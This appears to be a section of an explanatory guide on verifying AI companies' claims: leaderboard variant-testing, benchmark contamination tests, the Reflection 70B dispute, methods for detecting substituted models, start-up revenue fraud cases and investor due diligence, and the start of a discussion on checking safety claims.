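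An experiment by Singh and colleagues helps to estimate how many points picking the best of several scores can add. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. The 95% confidence intervals were about 21 points either side, so the standard deviation of a score was about 21 ÷ 1.96, or 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would therefore beat the average by a little over 20 points. Quadrupling the number of votes would halve that margin. Meta's 27 variants were presumably not identical, and real differences between them would have widened the spread.

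LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputes how much this matters. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the boost at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that it fades as new visitors vote. LMArena also argues that the gap between the two identical copies was ordinary noise, because their confidence intervals overlap. It adds that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any provider could submit variants as long as the site had capacity.

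The operators are right about the noise, but a company that submits several copies and publishes the highest score benefits from that noise. Their criticism of the researchers' simulation is stronger. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another, and the result depends on how far apart they assumed the variants to be. The operators' figure of 11 points is much closer to the result calculated above.

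LMArena also argues that its site does good by helping companies find their best model. That is reasonable if customers then get the model that earned the score. The high-profile Llama 4 entry was an experimental version of a model called Maverick. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It attributed Meta's conduct to how Meta had interpreted LMArena's policy, and added the publicly released version to the site.

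Private testing also gives a company more visitor requests to train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The site's operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by a language model, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Either way, a company can raise a benchmark score by training on similar requests, without seeing the test questions.

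The rules have since changed. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, companies may still test many variants, but a score from anonymous testing stays preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. A company that enters a model shortly before release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model. Arena still shares the results of unreleased variants only with their makers, so anyone relying on a score has to ask the company how many variants it tested.

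### A statistical test for memorised questions

A language model assigns a probability to every next word, and therefore to any text, including a list of test questions. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes how to use these probabilities to look for contamination without seeing the training data. If a benchmark's creators put the questions in an arbitrary order, a model that has memorised the file will assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one, because it has learned which question follows which, while a model that has never seen the file should show no such difference.

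In the simplest version of the test, the tester records the probability the model assigns to the questions in their published order, then does the same for 100 random shuffles of them. If the published order is more probable than all 100 shuffles, the chance of that result without contamination is 1 in 101, or about 1%. Stronger evidence would take many more shuffles.

Oren and colleagues' main version gets stronger evidence from the same number of shuffles. The tester splits a list of 1,000 questions into 50 blocks of 20. For each block, the tester takes the log probability the model assigns to the published order and subtracts the average log probability for about 50 shuffled versions of the same block. Without contamination, the 50 differences should average about zero. Suppose they average 2, with a standard deviation of 5. The standard error of the average is 5 ÷ √50, or about 0.71,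 so the average is 2.8 standard errors above zero. Chance alone would produce a result at least that high about three times in 1,000.

To test the method, the researchers trained a small model on text containing ten planted test sets, some included once and others up to 100 times. The method detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and missed the three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

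Oren and colleagues then ran 38 comparisons on five existing models and found little contamination. The lowest p-value, 0.001, was for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. With 38 comparisons, there is about a 4% chance of getting at least one result that low by luck, and they treat this one as borderline. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later applied the test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in small chat models from Google, Meta and Mistral.

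A positive result can be a false alarm if the published order was not arbitrary. If a file numbers its questions or puts duplicates side by side, even a model that has never seen it may assign a higher probability to the original order than to a shuffled one. For this reason, Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of the 57 subject tests in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark, after the method flagged models that should not have seen them.

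A negative result is even weaker as evidence of honesty. The test looks for a memorised question order, so a developer could evade it by shuffling the questions before training on them. It can also miss reworded or translated questions, and material from the books and websites the benchmark's creators drew on. The test also needs the model's probabilities, which many companies do not provide. Even a clear positive does not show how many points the contamination added to the score.

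### Reflection 70B

In September 2024 outsiders tried to check the scores claimed for Reflection 70B and could not establish which model had produced them. Matt Shumer, chief executive of HyperWrite, a small New York start-up, had announced the model, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that he said could catch its own mistakes before answering. He called it "the world's top open-source model". According to Davison's *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, he also wrote that it "beats GPT-4o on every benchmark tested".

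The testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the published model on MMLU within two days of the announcement. VentureBeat (2024) reports that the model scored no better than the older Llama 3, and well below the Llama 3.1 that Shumer claimed to have improved. Shumer replied that something had gone wrong when he uploaded the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and he gave some testers access to a version on a private server. Artificial Analysis found that this version did better, though not as well as he had claimed, but the firm could not verify which model it was testing. The Decoder reports that new weights released later did significantly worse than the private version.

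Meanwhile, users were questioning the hosted version. Some of its answers described it as Claude, a model made by Anthropic, while others left out the word "Claude" altogether. It also seemed to split text into units differently from Llama. Each model family splits text in its own way, so the point where an answer limited to ten units breaks off can help to identify the family. In *Report*, a discussion started by gileneo, one user called this evidence clear proof that the server was not running Reflection, while another blamed a faulty connection at a reseller. Air Street Press, an investor's publication, wrote that the model behind the server appeared to switch between Claude, two OpenAI models and a Llama model as people investigated.

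Shumer apologised on 10 September, saying that he "got ahead of" himself. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive AI had supplied training data and ran the server, denied ever using another company's model there. Shumer had invested in Glaive. In October Chaudhary published the weights, data and code, and blamed a bug in the code that marked the answers for inflating some of the scores. A second article by VentureBeat (2024) gives the original and revised figures:

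| Benchmark | Announced | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

Shumer acknowledged that the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported" (The Decoder, 2024). A marking bug could explain the lower maths scores, but not why a Llama model called itself Claude. Chaudhary said he could reproduce some of this behaviour without Claude. Sceptics replied that he had had a month to train a model to behave that way. Dated copies of the weights and server records from the first week would have been much better evidence than files released in October.

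### Tests for model substitution

Users of Reflection 70B suspected that they were being served a different model. Resellers can also swap models without telling customers. Many customers use a model through another company's interface, and that company saves money whenever it answers with a cheaper model.

Asking a model its name is a poor way to identify it. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave several models a hidden instruction saying they were Meta's Llama, and the models then named their maker correctly far less often. Even without the instruction, they rarely gave their size correctly.

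A better approach is to compare many answers from the service with answers from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that uses about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from each source and counts the positions at which two answers have the same word or word fragment. Suppose two answers to the same prompt from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions on average, for both the service and the trusted copy. If both run the same model, answers from different sources should also match at about 12 positions. The difference score adds the two same-source averages and subtracts twice the cross-source average, which gives 12 + 12 − 2 × 12 = 0. If the cross-source average falls to seven, the score is 12 + 12 − 2 × 7 = 10. The tester then shuffles the source labels on the answers many times to see how often chance produces a score that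 high.

With a 5% false-alarm rate, this method detected altered models in a median of 77.4% of trials. Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 services offering Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. False alarms would explain only one or two of those.

A difference does not prove substitution, though, because the provider may have compressed the model to save memory or set it up badly. Developers' own services can also change by accident. Anthropic traced poor answers from Claude in 2025 to several overlapping bugs, the first of which affected about 0.8% of requests to one model.

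In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited unofficial resellers, which claim to offer well-known models without regional restrictions. They identified 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers, so a reseller that supplied a different model could have corrupted published findings as well as cheated customers. They tested 24 models across three of these services with fingerprinting, which compares a model's answers to chosen questions with a library of known models' answers to find the closest match. Eleven matched a different model from the one advertised. On two services, for example, the model sold as OpenAI's GPT-5 looked more like GLM-4, a small open model.

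The researchers measured error rates on six services they had set up themselves. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, while Gao and colleagues' method wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest models would produce less than one failure on average, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain the eleven failures. But the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, and Zhang and colleagues do not treat a match as proof of which model was running or of intent to deceive.

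The fingerprint test identified all three resellers' versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the correct model, but their accuracy on a medical exam was about 37%, compared with 84% on Google's own service. The audit could not establish why.

A provider can make detection much harder by substituting another model only some of the time. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model produced 20% of the answers, Gao's method did no better than chance. *API-TAIL* (2026), a study by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses this by scoring each answer separately. The score measures how unlikely the answer is according to a trusted copy of the model, compared with what that copy would normally write. Honest changes of settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the tester first adjusts for that shift. If a substitute model was used, some answers still have very high scores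 after the adjustment, and the tester counts them.

API-TAIL raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits on each of 26 services that the researchers judged to be honest. With 200 requests, it caught a provider using a different model for 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Two older methods caught no substitutions in the set-ups where the researchers compared them. But API-TAIL failed completely in one set-up, even with twice as many requests, when the substitute was the previous version of the same model on its developer's own platform.

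Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose that five of 100 providers substitute models, and that a test catches 69% of them and wrongly flags 6.9% of the rest. It will flag three or four cheating providers and six or seven honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to repeat the test with new prompts and ask the provider about its settings before accusing anyone.

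API-TAIL also needs the weights of the model the company claims to serve, so it can't check closed models such as GPT-5. A reseller's customer can still compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's official service. If the developer itself might be switching models, the best available comparison is usually with answers saved earlier, which can reveal a change but not its cause.

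Providers could make it easier to check which model produced an answer. Some return the probabilities behind each answer, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest evidence available from software alone, although small differences between machines make it less precise. Secure hardware can certify which model is running. In their trial, this reduced the number of words a busy server could process by less than 3%. However, the provider has to agree to install the hardware, and the customer has to trust its manufacturer.

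### The order of work

The tester first needs to get the right model. If the weights are public, the tester should download them and keep a dated copy. Otherwise the tester needs an account that the company has no reason to recognise, as with Nate, and should save every answer. Cai and colleagues warn that a provider could recognise famous benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model, so it helps to reword some of them and mix them with ordinary requests.

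The tester should next rerun the benchmark with the company's published settings, including the prompt, the number of attempts and the code that marks the answers. Before that, the tester should run the same set-up on a model whose score is well established. If that score comes out wrong, the set-up is probably at fault. Chaudhary's bug was in the marking code, so marking a few dozen answers by hand is also worthwhile. A gap of a point or two between the rerun and the company's score may be chance, by the same arithmetic as for Nate's orders, but a large gap needs an explanation. If the company won't publish its settings, nobody can properly reproduce the score.

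A successful rerun doesn't rule out contamination, because a model that has memorised the answers will produce them again. The tester therefore needs questions that have never been published. Scale AI wrote new school maths problems in the style of GSM8K and retested several families of models. According to Air Street Press, the Gemini, GPT and Claude models showed little sign of overfitting to the old problems, while the Phi and Mistral models did poorly. Testing several models matters because the new questions may be harder. If most models lose three points and one loses fifteen, memorisation becomes a good explanation for the larger drop. The new questions become less useful once the tester sends them to a company's server, because the company can keep them.

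Finally, the tester should compare the results with those of independent testers. For a model on sale in late 2026, those results should come from the same few months, because companies may have since replaced the rival models in a spring table, or the version of the model it tested. The tester should also check how each outside tester accessed the model. Artificial Analysis's first test of Reflection 70B was independent because it used weights that anyone could download, but its second used a server whose contents Shumer's side controlled, so it was not independent.

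## Checking customers, revenue and credentials

AI start-ups can also mislead people about facts that have little to do with AI, such as how many customers they have, how much those customers pay and where the founder used to work. Several of the larger fraud cases against AI companies involve such claims. When US prosecutors charged two former executives of the training-software company iLearningEngines in April 2026, they emphasised investors' excitement about AI in their press release. But the conduct they alleged was ordinary accounting fraud, as the law firm Debevoise points out in *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026).

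Checking whether a school district pays for a chatbot requires no technical knowledge. But founders usually supply the evidence themselves, and forging a bank statement or a reference is easier than building a working product.

### iLearningEngines

For 2023, iLearningEngines reported $421 million in revenue, more than 1,000 business customers and about 4.4 million licensed users. It joined the Nasdaq exchange in April 2024 by merging with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises money to buy a private business. Its market value peaked at $1.5 billion.

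Prosecutors accuse Harish Chidambaran, the founder and former chief executive of a bankrupt AI company, and Farhan Naqvi, its former finance chief, of fabricating "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue. *Ex-CEO, ex-CFO of bankrupt AI company charged with fraud* (Stempel, 2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, at least 90% of the company's 2023 revenue was invented. Lawyers for the two men did not immediately respond to requests for comment. Many of the supposed customers were allegedly shell companies belonging to employees, friends and relatives. The executives allegedly sent these companies money from investors and lenders, and the companies sent it back as payment for software, in what prosecutors call "round-trip" transfers.

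A quick look at the bank account can miss a round trip. Suppose a company sends $1 million to a friend's firm and calls it a payment for data, and the friend returns it as a payment for software. The bank statement shows a real deposit from a customer, and revenue has risen by $1 million, but the company has no more cash than before. If the two do this ten times in a year, the same $1 million produces $10 million of revenue. The trick can still be detected because the outgoing payments have to appear somewhere in the accounts, usually as costs.

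In August 2024, Hindenburg Research's *iLearningEngines* drew attention to very large, suspicious costs at the company of that name. An unnamed "Technology Partner" had collected $389.4 million of the company's 2023 revenue, about 93% of the total. The company set $388.2 million of charges for the partner's services against that sum, so the relationship left it only $1.2 million better off. Hindenburg had bet that the shares would fall and stood to profit from the accusation, but anyone could check these figures in the company's own filings.

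In November 2023 the SEC had asked whether the partner was a related party, meaning a business with close ties to the company or its managers, and iLearningEngines said it was not. Hindenburg worked out who the partner was from a loan document that iLearningEngines had filed, which named a Dubai company as party to an agreement with the same date as the partner's. An archived copy of the Dubai company's website from February 2020 listed Chidambaran as its American contact, and Indian company records showed that two of the three directors of the Dubai company's Indian affiliate were senior iLearningEngines employees.

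Hindenburg also looked for the customers. iLearningEngines had reported $138 million of Indian revenue for 2022, while its only Indian subsidiary reported about $853,000 for the year to March 2023. Another part of the group could have recorded the Indian sales, so the gap alone doesn't prove the revenue was false. The customers are harder to explain. The Indian partner featured most in the company's publicity, a school for civil-service candidates, had total revenue of about $649,000. Over two million of the claimed users came with an Oklahoma training firm that iLearningEngines had bought for $722,000. Hindenburg estimated that each of these users would have to bring in about $45 a year to fit the reported revenue, but one school district's contract set the price at $2.75 per employee.

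Before the merger, much of this evidence was available in company registries, web archives and published contracts. iLearningEngines called the allegations misleading and speculative (Katje, 2024, *iLearningEngines Shares Fall On Short Report, Company Responds*), but its shares lost more than half their value. Prosecutors allege that the executives then gave a lender a false confirmation of a contract and arranged more round trips. The company filed for bankruptcy that December and, according to Debevoise, left more than $50 million in unpaid liabilities.

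Investors had meanwhile filed a class action. In March 2026 Miller & Chevalier (2026), the law firm representing Chidambaran, announced that a federal court had permanently dismissed it. According to the firm, the investors had failed to allege adequately that the defendants made misstatements they could sue over, intended to deceive, or caused the losses. The indictment became public three weeks later. Neither the dismissal nor the indictment establishes whether the customers were real. Courts base this kind of dismissal on the contents of the complaint, usually before investors can demand internal records, and the indictment consists of allegations.

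### Joonko

Joonko sold recruitment software that it said used AI to find candidates from under-represented groups. Its founder, Ilit Raz, allegedly told investors that it had more than 100 customers, including Fortune 500 companies, as well as over $1 million in revenue and 100,000 active candidates. The SEC (2024) alleges that she backed this up with invented testimonials from several companies and defrauded investors of at least $21 million.

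One investor became suspicious in 2023 and asked for bank statements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Raz emailed a forged statement on 3 April showing an average balance of more than $5 million, when the true balance was millions lower. Five days later she sent purchase orders, many of which prosecutors say were also false. The investor confronted her in mid-2023. Insurance Journal (2024) reports that, according to the complaint, she then admitted forging bank statements and contracts and lying about Joonko's revenue and customers.

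*AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, by Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, compares the charges that the SEC and prosecutors each brought against Raz in June 2024. The indictment concentrates on revenue and customers and cites no specific false claim about AI. The SEC also disputes what Raz said about the technology, including a claim that it used "seven different AI algorithms". The prosecutors' case was probably easier to bring, since a bank can confirm what was in an account, whereas experts might disagree about what counts as an AI algorithm.

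### AllHere and the Los Angeles schools

AllHere made chatbots for schools. In the spring of 2021 its founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, allegedly told investors that the company had earned about $3.7 million in 2020, had $2.5 million in cash and counted the New York City and Atlanta school systems among its customers. Prosecutors say it had earned about $11,000, had $494,000 in cash and had no contract with either school system. She raised nearly $10 million, according to their press release, which is reproduced in full in AI Incident Database's *CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Startup Company Charged With Defrauding Investors* (2024).

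She had also described the $3.7 million as annual recurring revenue (ARR) from 92 customers. Law360's *AI School Tech Founder Stole $10M From Investors, DOJ Says* reports that the indictment put the true ARR at about $5,400 and that AllHere never had more than 31 customers.

Investors and an outside accountant discovered the alleged fraud by accident, when they noticed that AllHere's accounts did not match the figures investors had received. Smith-Griffin then allegedly set up an email account in the name of the company's outside financial consultant and used it to send more false documents to her largest investor. Prosecutors also allege that she alone controlled communications with investors, board members and customers. She allegedly had this control even though one of the biggest investors had recruited prominent education leaders to the board, according to *Feds Charge Once-Lauded AllHere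 AI Founder in $10M Scheme to Defraud Investors* (Keierleber, 2024).

Blume, Winton and Mejia (2026) report in *LAUSD Superintendent Carvalho Breaks Silence on FBI Raid of His Home, Office* that Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty. In April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin*.

AllHere did have one big customer, the Los Angeles Unified School District, which is the second largest in the United States. The district had agreed to pay up to $6 million over five years for a chatbot called Ed to answer families' questions about grades, tests and attendance. It launched Ed in March 2024. Three months later, AllHere sent most of its staff home without pay, and the district switched Ed off because, according to LA School Report, nobody at AllHere was left to supervise it.

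By then the district had paid about $3 million. Blume and colleagues describe this as payment for services that AllHere had provided, so not all of it was necessarily wasted, but families lost the chatbot. Keierleber (2024) reported in *L.A. schools probe charges its hyped, now-defunct AI chatbot misused student data* that the district's inspector general opened an inquiry after a former AllHere engineer raised concerns about how the company handled pupils' information.

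The damage continued after AllHere closed. In February 2026 the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, in connection with the AllHere contract. He was then on paid leave until he resigned in June. Carvalho denies wrongdoing and had not been charged with a crime when he resigned, according to *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief’s Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026).

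Smith-Griffin's alleged lies were aimed at investors, and the district was one of AllHere's few real customers. But a customer who depends on a start-up for years has much the same interest in its finances as a shareholder. The Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD's highly touted AI chatbot to help students fails to deliver* (2024) quotes a University of Southern California researcher who held the district ultimately responsible for not investigating further. The district could reasonably have asked AllHere how many months its cash would last and who would run Ed if the company failed.

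### Inflating ARR without forgery

A founder can exaggerate revenue without forging anything, and annual recurring revenue (ARR) makes this fairly easy. Accounting standards define revenue but not ARR, so each company decides what to include. Most multiply one month's subscription income by twelve, which assumes customers will stay for a year.

Suppose a start-up has ten customers on three-month trials starting in January, each paying $5,000 a month. It reports ARR of 10 × $5,000 × 12 = $600,000. If six of them leave when the trials end, ARR falls to 4 × $5,000 × 12 = $240,000. Over the year, the company collects $150,000 from the ten trials and $180,000 from the four customers who stay, a total of $330,000. An investor valuing the company at 20 times ARR would put it at $12 million in March and $4.8 million in April.

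Every payment in this example was real, so the bank statements would have supported the founder's claim. Whether the $600,000 was misrepresentation depends on how the founder described it to the investor. "We have ten trial customers, and if they all stay they will bring in $600,000 a year" is accurate. "We have $600,000 in ARR" omits that any customer could leave within three months, which most investors would want to know.

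A company can also raise its ARR by including one-off payments. If a customer pays a one-off set-up fee of $10,000 in the month used to calculate ARR, multiplying by twelve turns it into $120,000. The company can also count customers who have signed but not started to pay, keep counting customers who have given notice, or use list prices instead of discounted ones. A customer who pays $500 a month for a product listed at $5,000 a month brings in $6,000 a year, but would add $60,000 to ARR at list price.

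The charges against Gökçe Güven, the founder of Kalder, combine this kind of exaggeration with alleged forgery. Kalder was a financial-technology company in New York that ran loyalty and rewards programmes for brands, not an AI company. Its 2024 pitch document said that 26 brands were "using Kalder", that another 53 were on a free version, and that ARR had reached $1.2 million. Prosecutors say that some of these brands had agreed only to short pilots, typically at a steep discount, and that others had no agreement at all. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Startup CEO Charged With Fraud* alleges that Güven kept two sets of books, an accurate one prepared by Kalder's outside accountants and one with inflated figures for investors. It also alleges that investors received the inflated figures and put in about $7 million.

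A brand halfway through a cheap pilot is, in a sense, "using Kalder". An investor could have resolved the ambiguity by asking how many brands had paid full price for at least six months. That question leaves little room for interpretation, so an inflated count would be plainly false.

AI companies face similar accusations about ARR. In September 2024 a court unsealed an indictment accusing Baba Nadimpalli, the founder of the AI start-up SKAEL, of misleading investors about its revenue and ARR while raising more than $40 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Founder And Former CEO Of Artificial Intelligence Start-Up SKAEL Charged*).

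### Calling the customers

The most useful check, and one of the cheapest, is for the investor to ask for the full list of customers and call some of them. It matters a great deal that the investor, rather than the startup, chooses which customers to call.

For example, suppose AllHere's founder had given an investor a list of 92 customers, of which 31 were real, the most AllHere ever had. If the investor had picked five names at random, the chance that all five were real would have been (31 × 30 × 29 × 28 × 27) ÷ (92 × 91 × 90 × 89 × 88), or about 1 in 290. With three names, the chance would have been less than 4%. If the founder had picked the names, the investor could have called all 31 real customers without suspecting anything.

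Random calls are much less likely to catch fake customers when there are only a few. If only nine of the 92 customers were invented, five calls would miss all of them about 59% of the time. So the investor should also call the largest customers, because a few big accounts often bring in most of a young company's revenue. Only three of AllHere's customers were ever worth more than $100,000, according to Keierleber.

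The investor must find the customer's contact details independently. A telephone number from the founder could belong to anyone, and Smith-Griffin allegedly impersonated a consultant by email. It is safer to call the customer's main switchboard and ask for the department that would use the product. Checking AllHere's customers would have been especially simple, because the largest organisations on its list were public bodies. Their purchasing offices can usually confirm whether a contract exists, and an investor who gets no answer can file a public records request.

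A real person at a real company may still give a misleading answer. Kubient, for example, had agreed to pay the client that praised a product test that never took place. So the caller should ask what the customer uses the product for, what it pays, when it can end the contract, and whether it receives money from the start-up or owns shares in it. If the investor has never heard of the customer, the official company register will often name its directors. Hindenburg connected iLearningEngines's employees with the Dubai company's affiliate this way.

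Founders sometimes object that calls to their customers will alarm them or reveal a confidential deal to competitors. This concern is fair early in the talks, when thirty investors may be looking, but much weaker once the two sides have agreed a price and signed a confidentiality agreement. The investor can then make the calls as the final check before paying.

### Bank records, contracts and auditors

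After checking customers, the investor should check revenue. Joonko's investor asked about revenue, but the answer came by email from the person under suspicion. The founder can instead authorise the bank to send statements directly to the investor. A weaker alternative is for the founder to log in to the account while the investor watches and chooses which months to open.

The investor should then match the deposits with the customer list. If AllHere had earned $3.7 million from 92 customers, each customer would have paid about $40,000 on average. Deposits of $11,000 for the whole year would have shown that the claim was false. The investor should also check outgoing payments for round trips, and ask the startup to explain any business that is both a customer and a supplier. iLearningEngines, for example, had disclosed that one customer paid it $50.3 million a year and that it paid the same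 customer about $30 million a year for data. Companies sometimes buy from their customers, but an investor should find out what the data was and whether anybody else would have paid that price.

Bank records can't show whether the income will continue, so the investor should next read the contracts, including the clauses on how and when the customer can leave. In the example of the ten trials, the bank statements would have supported ARR of $600,000, but the first page of any contract would probably have mentioned the three-month term. A contract's headline value can also mislead. The Los Angeles contract was for "up to" $6 million over five years, an average of $1.2 million a year, but the $6 million was a ceiling, and the district stopped after paying half of it. The investor should also ask the customer about any side agreements, such as an email promising a refund, because the founder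 may leave those out of the folder.

Finally, the investor should call the company's auditor or accountant, again on a number found independently, and ask whether the accounts in the pitch match the ones the firm prepared. If the allegations about Kalder are right, that call would have exposed the second set of books in a few minutes. An accountant normally needs the company's permission to talk, and if the founder refuses it, the investor should ask why.

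This call shows whether the founder has altered the accounts, but not whether the original accounts were true. An auditor can receive consistent paperwork for work that was never done, as happened at Kubient. Marcum, the auditor of iLearningEngines, had paid a $10 million penalty in 2023 after the SEC found widespread failings in its audits, mainly of SPACs. According to the SEC's order, as quoted by Hindenburg Research, Marcum's background checks on new clients relied on cursory internet searches and a form on which the client's own staff disclosed any relevant facts. The order concerned Marcum's earlier work, not its audit of iLearningEngines, but an investor should still look up an auditor's disciplinary record before relying on its audit.

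### People and certificates

Investors in very young companies often have no revenue to check and rely mainly on the founder's background. Forged references can get past even a government. In the autumn of 2025, American officials issued Güven a visa for people of "extraordinary ability". She had allegedly signed the letters of support herself in the names of business executives, without their knowledge. As with customers, the remedy is to find each referee's contact details independently and ask whether they wrote the letter.

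A university's registry can confirm a degree, its subject and its date, usually with the graduate's consent. The subject and date matter because a founder who "studied at" a university may have taken only a summer course there. If a founder claims to have written an important paper, the checker should read the author list and any note on who did what, and then ask a co-author, because the founder's own description is rarely the best evidence. The tenth of twelve authors may have designed the main experiment or may have supplied some data.

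Former employers will often confirm only job titles and dates, but even those can reveal discrepancies. According to an iLearningEngines prospectus, the startup's president had worked for an outside technology company until 2014, but Hindenburg found archived copies of that company's website that still listed him as its chief executive in 2019. This mattered because Hindenburg had identified the outside company as part of the business behind the Technology Partner. Old web pages are useful here because someone writing a biography today may have forgotten what they published years ago.

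Investigators can also use archives to check a company's claimed standing in its field. iLearningEngines called itself an "early pioneer in enterprise AI". Its predecessor's website did not mention AI in March 2017, and the earliest saved copy of iLearningEngines' own site, from that November, mentioned machine learning once. The only patent Hindenburg found concerned rewards for people who learned about their health. The company might have done early AI work in secret, but a pioneer would normally leave some sign of it, such as a paper, a patent or a former colleague who remembers the project.

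Prizes and famous supporters are poor substitutes for these checks. Smith-Griffin had a Harvard degree, a place on the Forbes "30 Under 30" list and a former head of Chicago's public schools on her board. The degree and the honours were real, but they did not show that anyone had looked at AllHere's bank account. Rachel White, who studies school leadership at the University of Texas at Austin, warned in the article by Peetz Stephens and colleagues that buyers still need to do their own checks when a trusted person makes a recommendation.

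Security certificates raise a similar problem. Customers who hand over sensitive data usually want proof that the supplier protects it, but few can inspect the supplier's systems, so they accept a certificate from an outside assessor. In a case outside the AI industry, prosecutors accused the chief executive of a data-centre company of deceiving a customer, the SEC, into believing that his data centre held the highest rating for reliability and security. The SEC paid the company about $10.7 million between 2012 and 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Data Center Company CEO Indicted for Major Fraud and Making False Statements*.

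To check a certificate, the customer should ask the issuing body directly whether it is genuine and still valid. The customer should also check whether the issuer is credible by finding out who accredits it, who pays it and whether it has ever refused a certificate. The customer should then read what the certificate covers, because one that applies to a company's office network in 2024 is weak evidence about a product launched in 2026. The full report behind a certificate is much more useful than a badge on a website, because it should describe which tests the assessor ran and which ones the company failed. If several clients of one assessor have near-identical reports, somebody may have filled in a template without doing the tests.

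### How much investors check

The criminal cases suggest that some professional investors check little before they invest. Prosecutors say that Smith-Griffin misled AllHere's investors from November 2020 until June 2024, and that this was discovered only by accident. The Joonko investor asked for bank statements in 2023, after the company had raised about $17 million the previous June. More than a dozen investors put money into Kalder. When so many people invest in one small round, each may assume that another has called the customers.

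Paying for expert advice did not necessarily mean that someone checked the revenue. Before iLearningEngines joined the stock exchange, an investment bank received $650,000 for an opinion on whether the price of the merger was fair. It based its valuation on the company's reported and forecast revenue. If 90% of the reported revenue was invented, as prosecutors allege, careful calculations could not have made the valuation accurate. Most of the SPAC's shareholders had asked for their money back by the time the merger closed, and the fund fell from $287.5 million to $5.9 million. SPAC shareholders can take back their original stake whatever they think of the deal, and many do so routinely, so the withdrawals don't necessarily show that they were suspicious.

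These cases can't show how much a typical investor checks, because investors who find a problem and decline to invest seldom appear in an indictment. The AllHere case may include one such investor, a private equity firm that Smith-Griffin asked for another $35 million. The firm decided not to invest, but prosecutors do not say why. Most of the dozens of venture capitalists Güven approached evidently did not invest in Kalder either, though investors turn down most start-ups for reasons unrelated to fraud.

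Rhinesmith and colleagues advise investors to bring in technical specialists and to write the company's main claims into the investment contract. A founder who has to sign a statement that the customer list is complete and the ARR figure excludes trials may correct both before signing. If the statement later proves false, the investor has a clearer case in court. But a signed statement is worth little once the start-up has run out of money, as creditors of AllHere and iLearningEngines found, so it works best alongside the telephone calls.

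## Checking what AI developers say about safety

Outsiders can seldom confirm a claim about an AI model's safety the way a bank can confirm a balance or a school district can confirm a contract. The test results, the logs of what the model did and the notes of the release approval meeting are usually all on the developer's computers.

A customer who doubts a sales claim can also try the product, but there is no such test for a claim about a disaster that hasn't happened. Suppose a developer says its models have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, when the true figure is 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 90% (0.99¹⁰) on the developer's figure and about 60% (0.95¹⁰) on the true one. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the developer was right. Near misses are more common than catastrophes and so provide more evidence,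 but the public usually hears about them only if the developer notices and reports them.

Developers also choose how they describe their own safety. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for which risks it tests and which safeguards each level of risk requires. The developer writes the framework, picks the tests, decides whether the model passed, and reports the outcome in a system card published with the model. Pieces Technologies similarly graded its own errors on its own scale. The researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not yet make "structured, standardized claims" about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute.

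### Promises, records, tests and judgements

How to check a safety claim depends on what kind of claim it is. For example, a developer might make four kinds of claim about filters meant to stop its chatbot from helping anyone make a weapon. "We will not release a stronger model until the filters work on it" is a promise. "The filters checked every conversation last year" is a report that the company followed a rule. "The filters blocked 99% of dangerous requests in our trial" is a test result, and "The risk that our chatbot helps someone make a weapon is low" is an overall judgement. The 99% figure could be accurate even if the filters were off for most of the year, so a checker should separate these claims before testing any of them.

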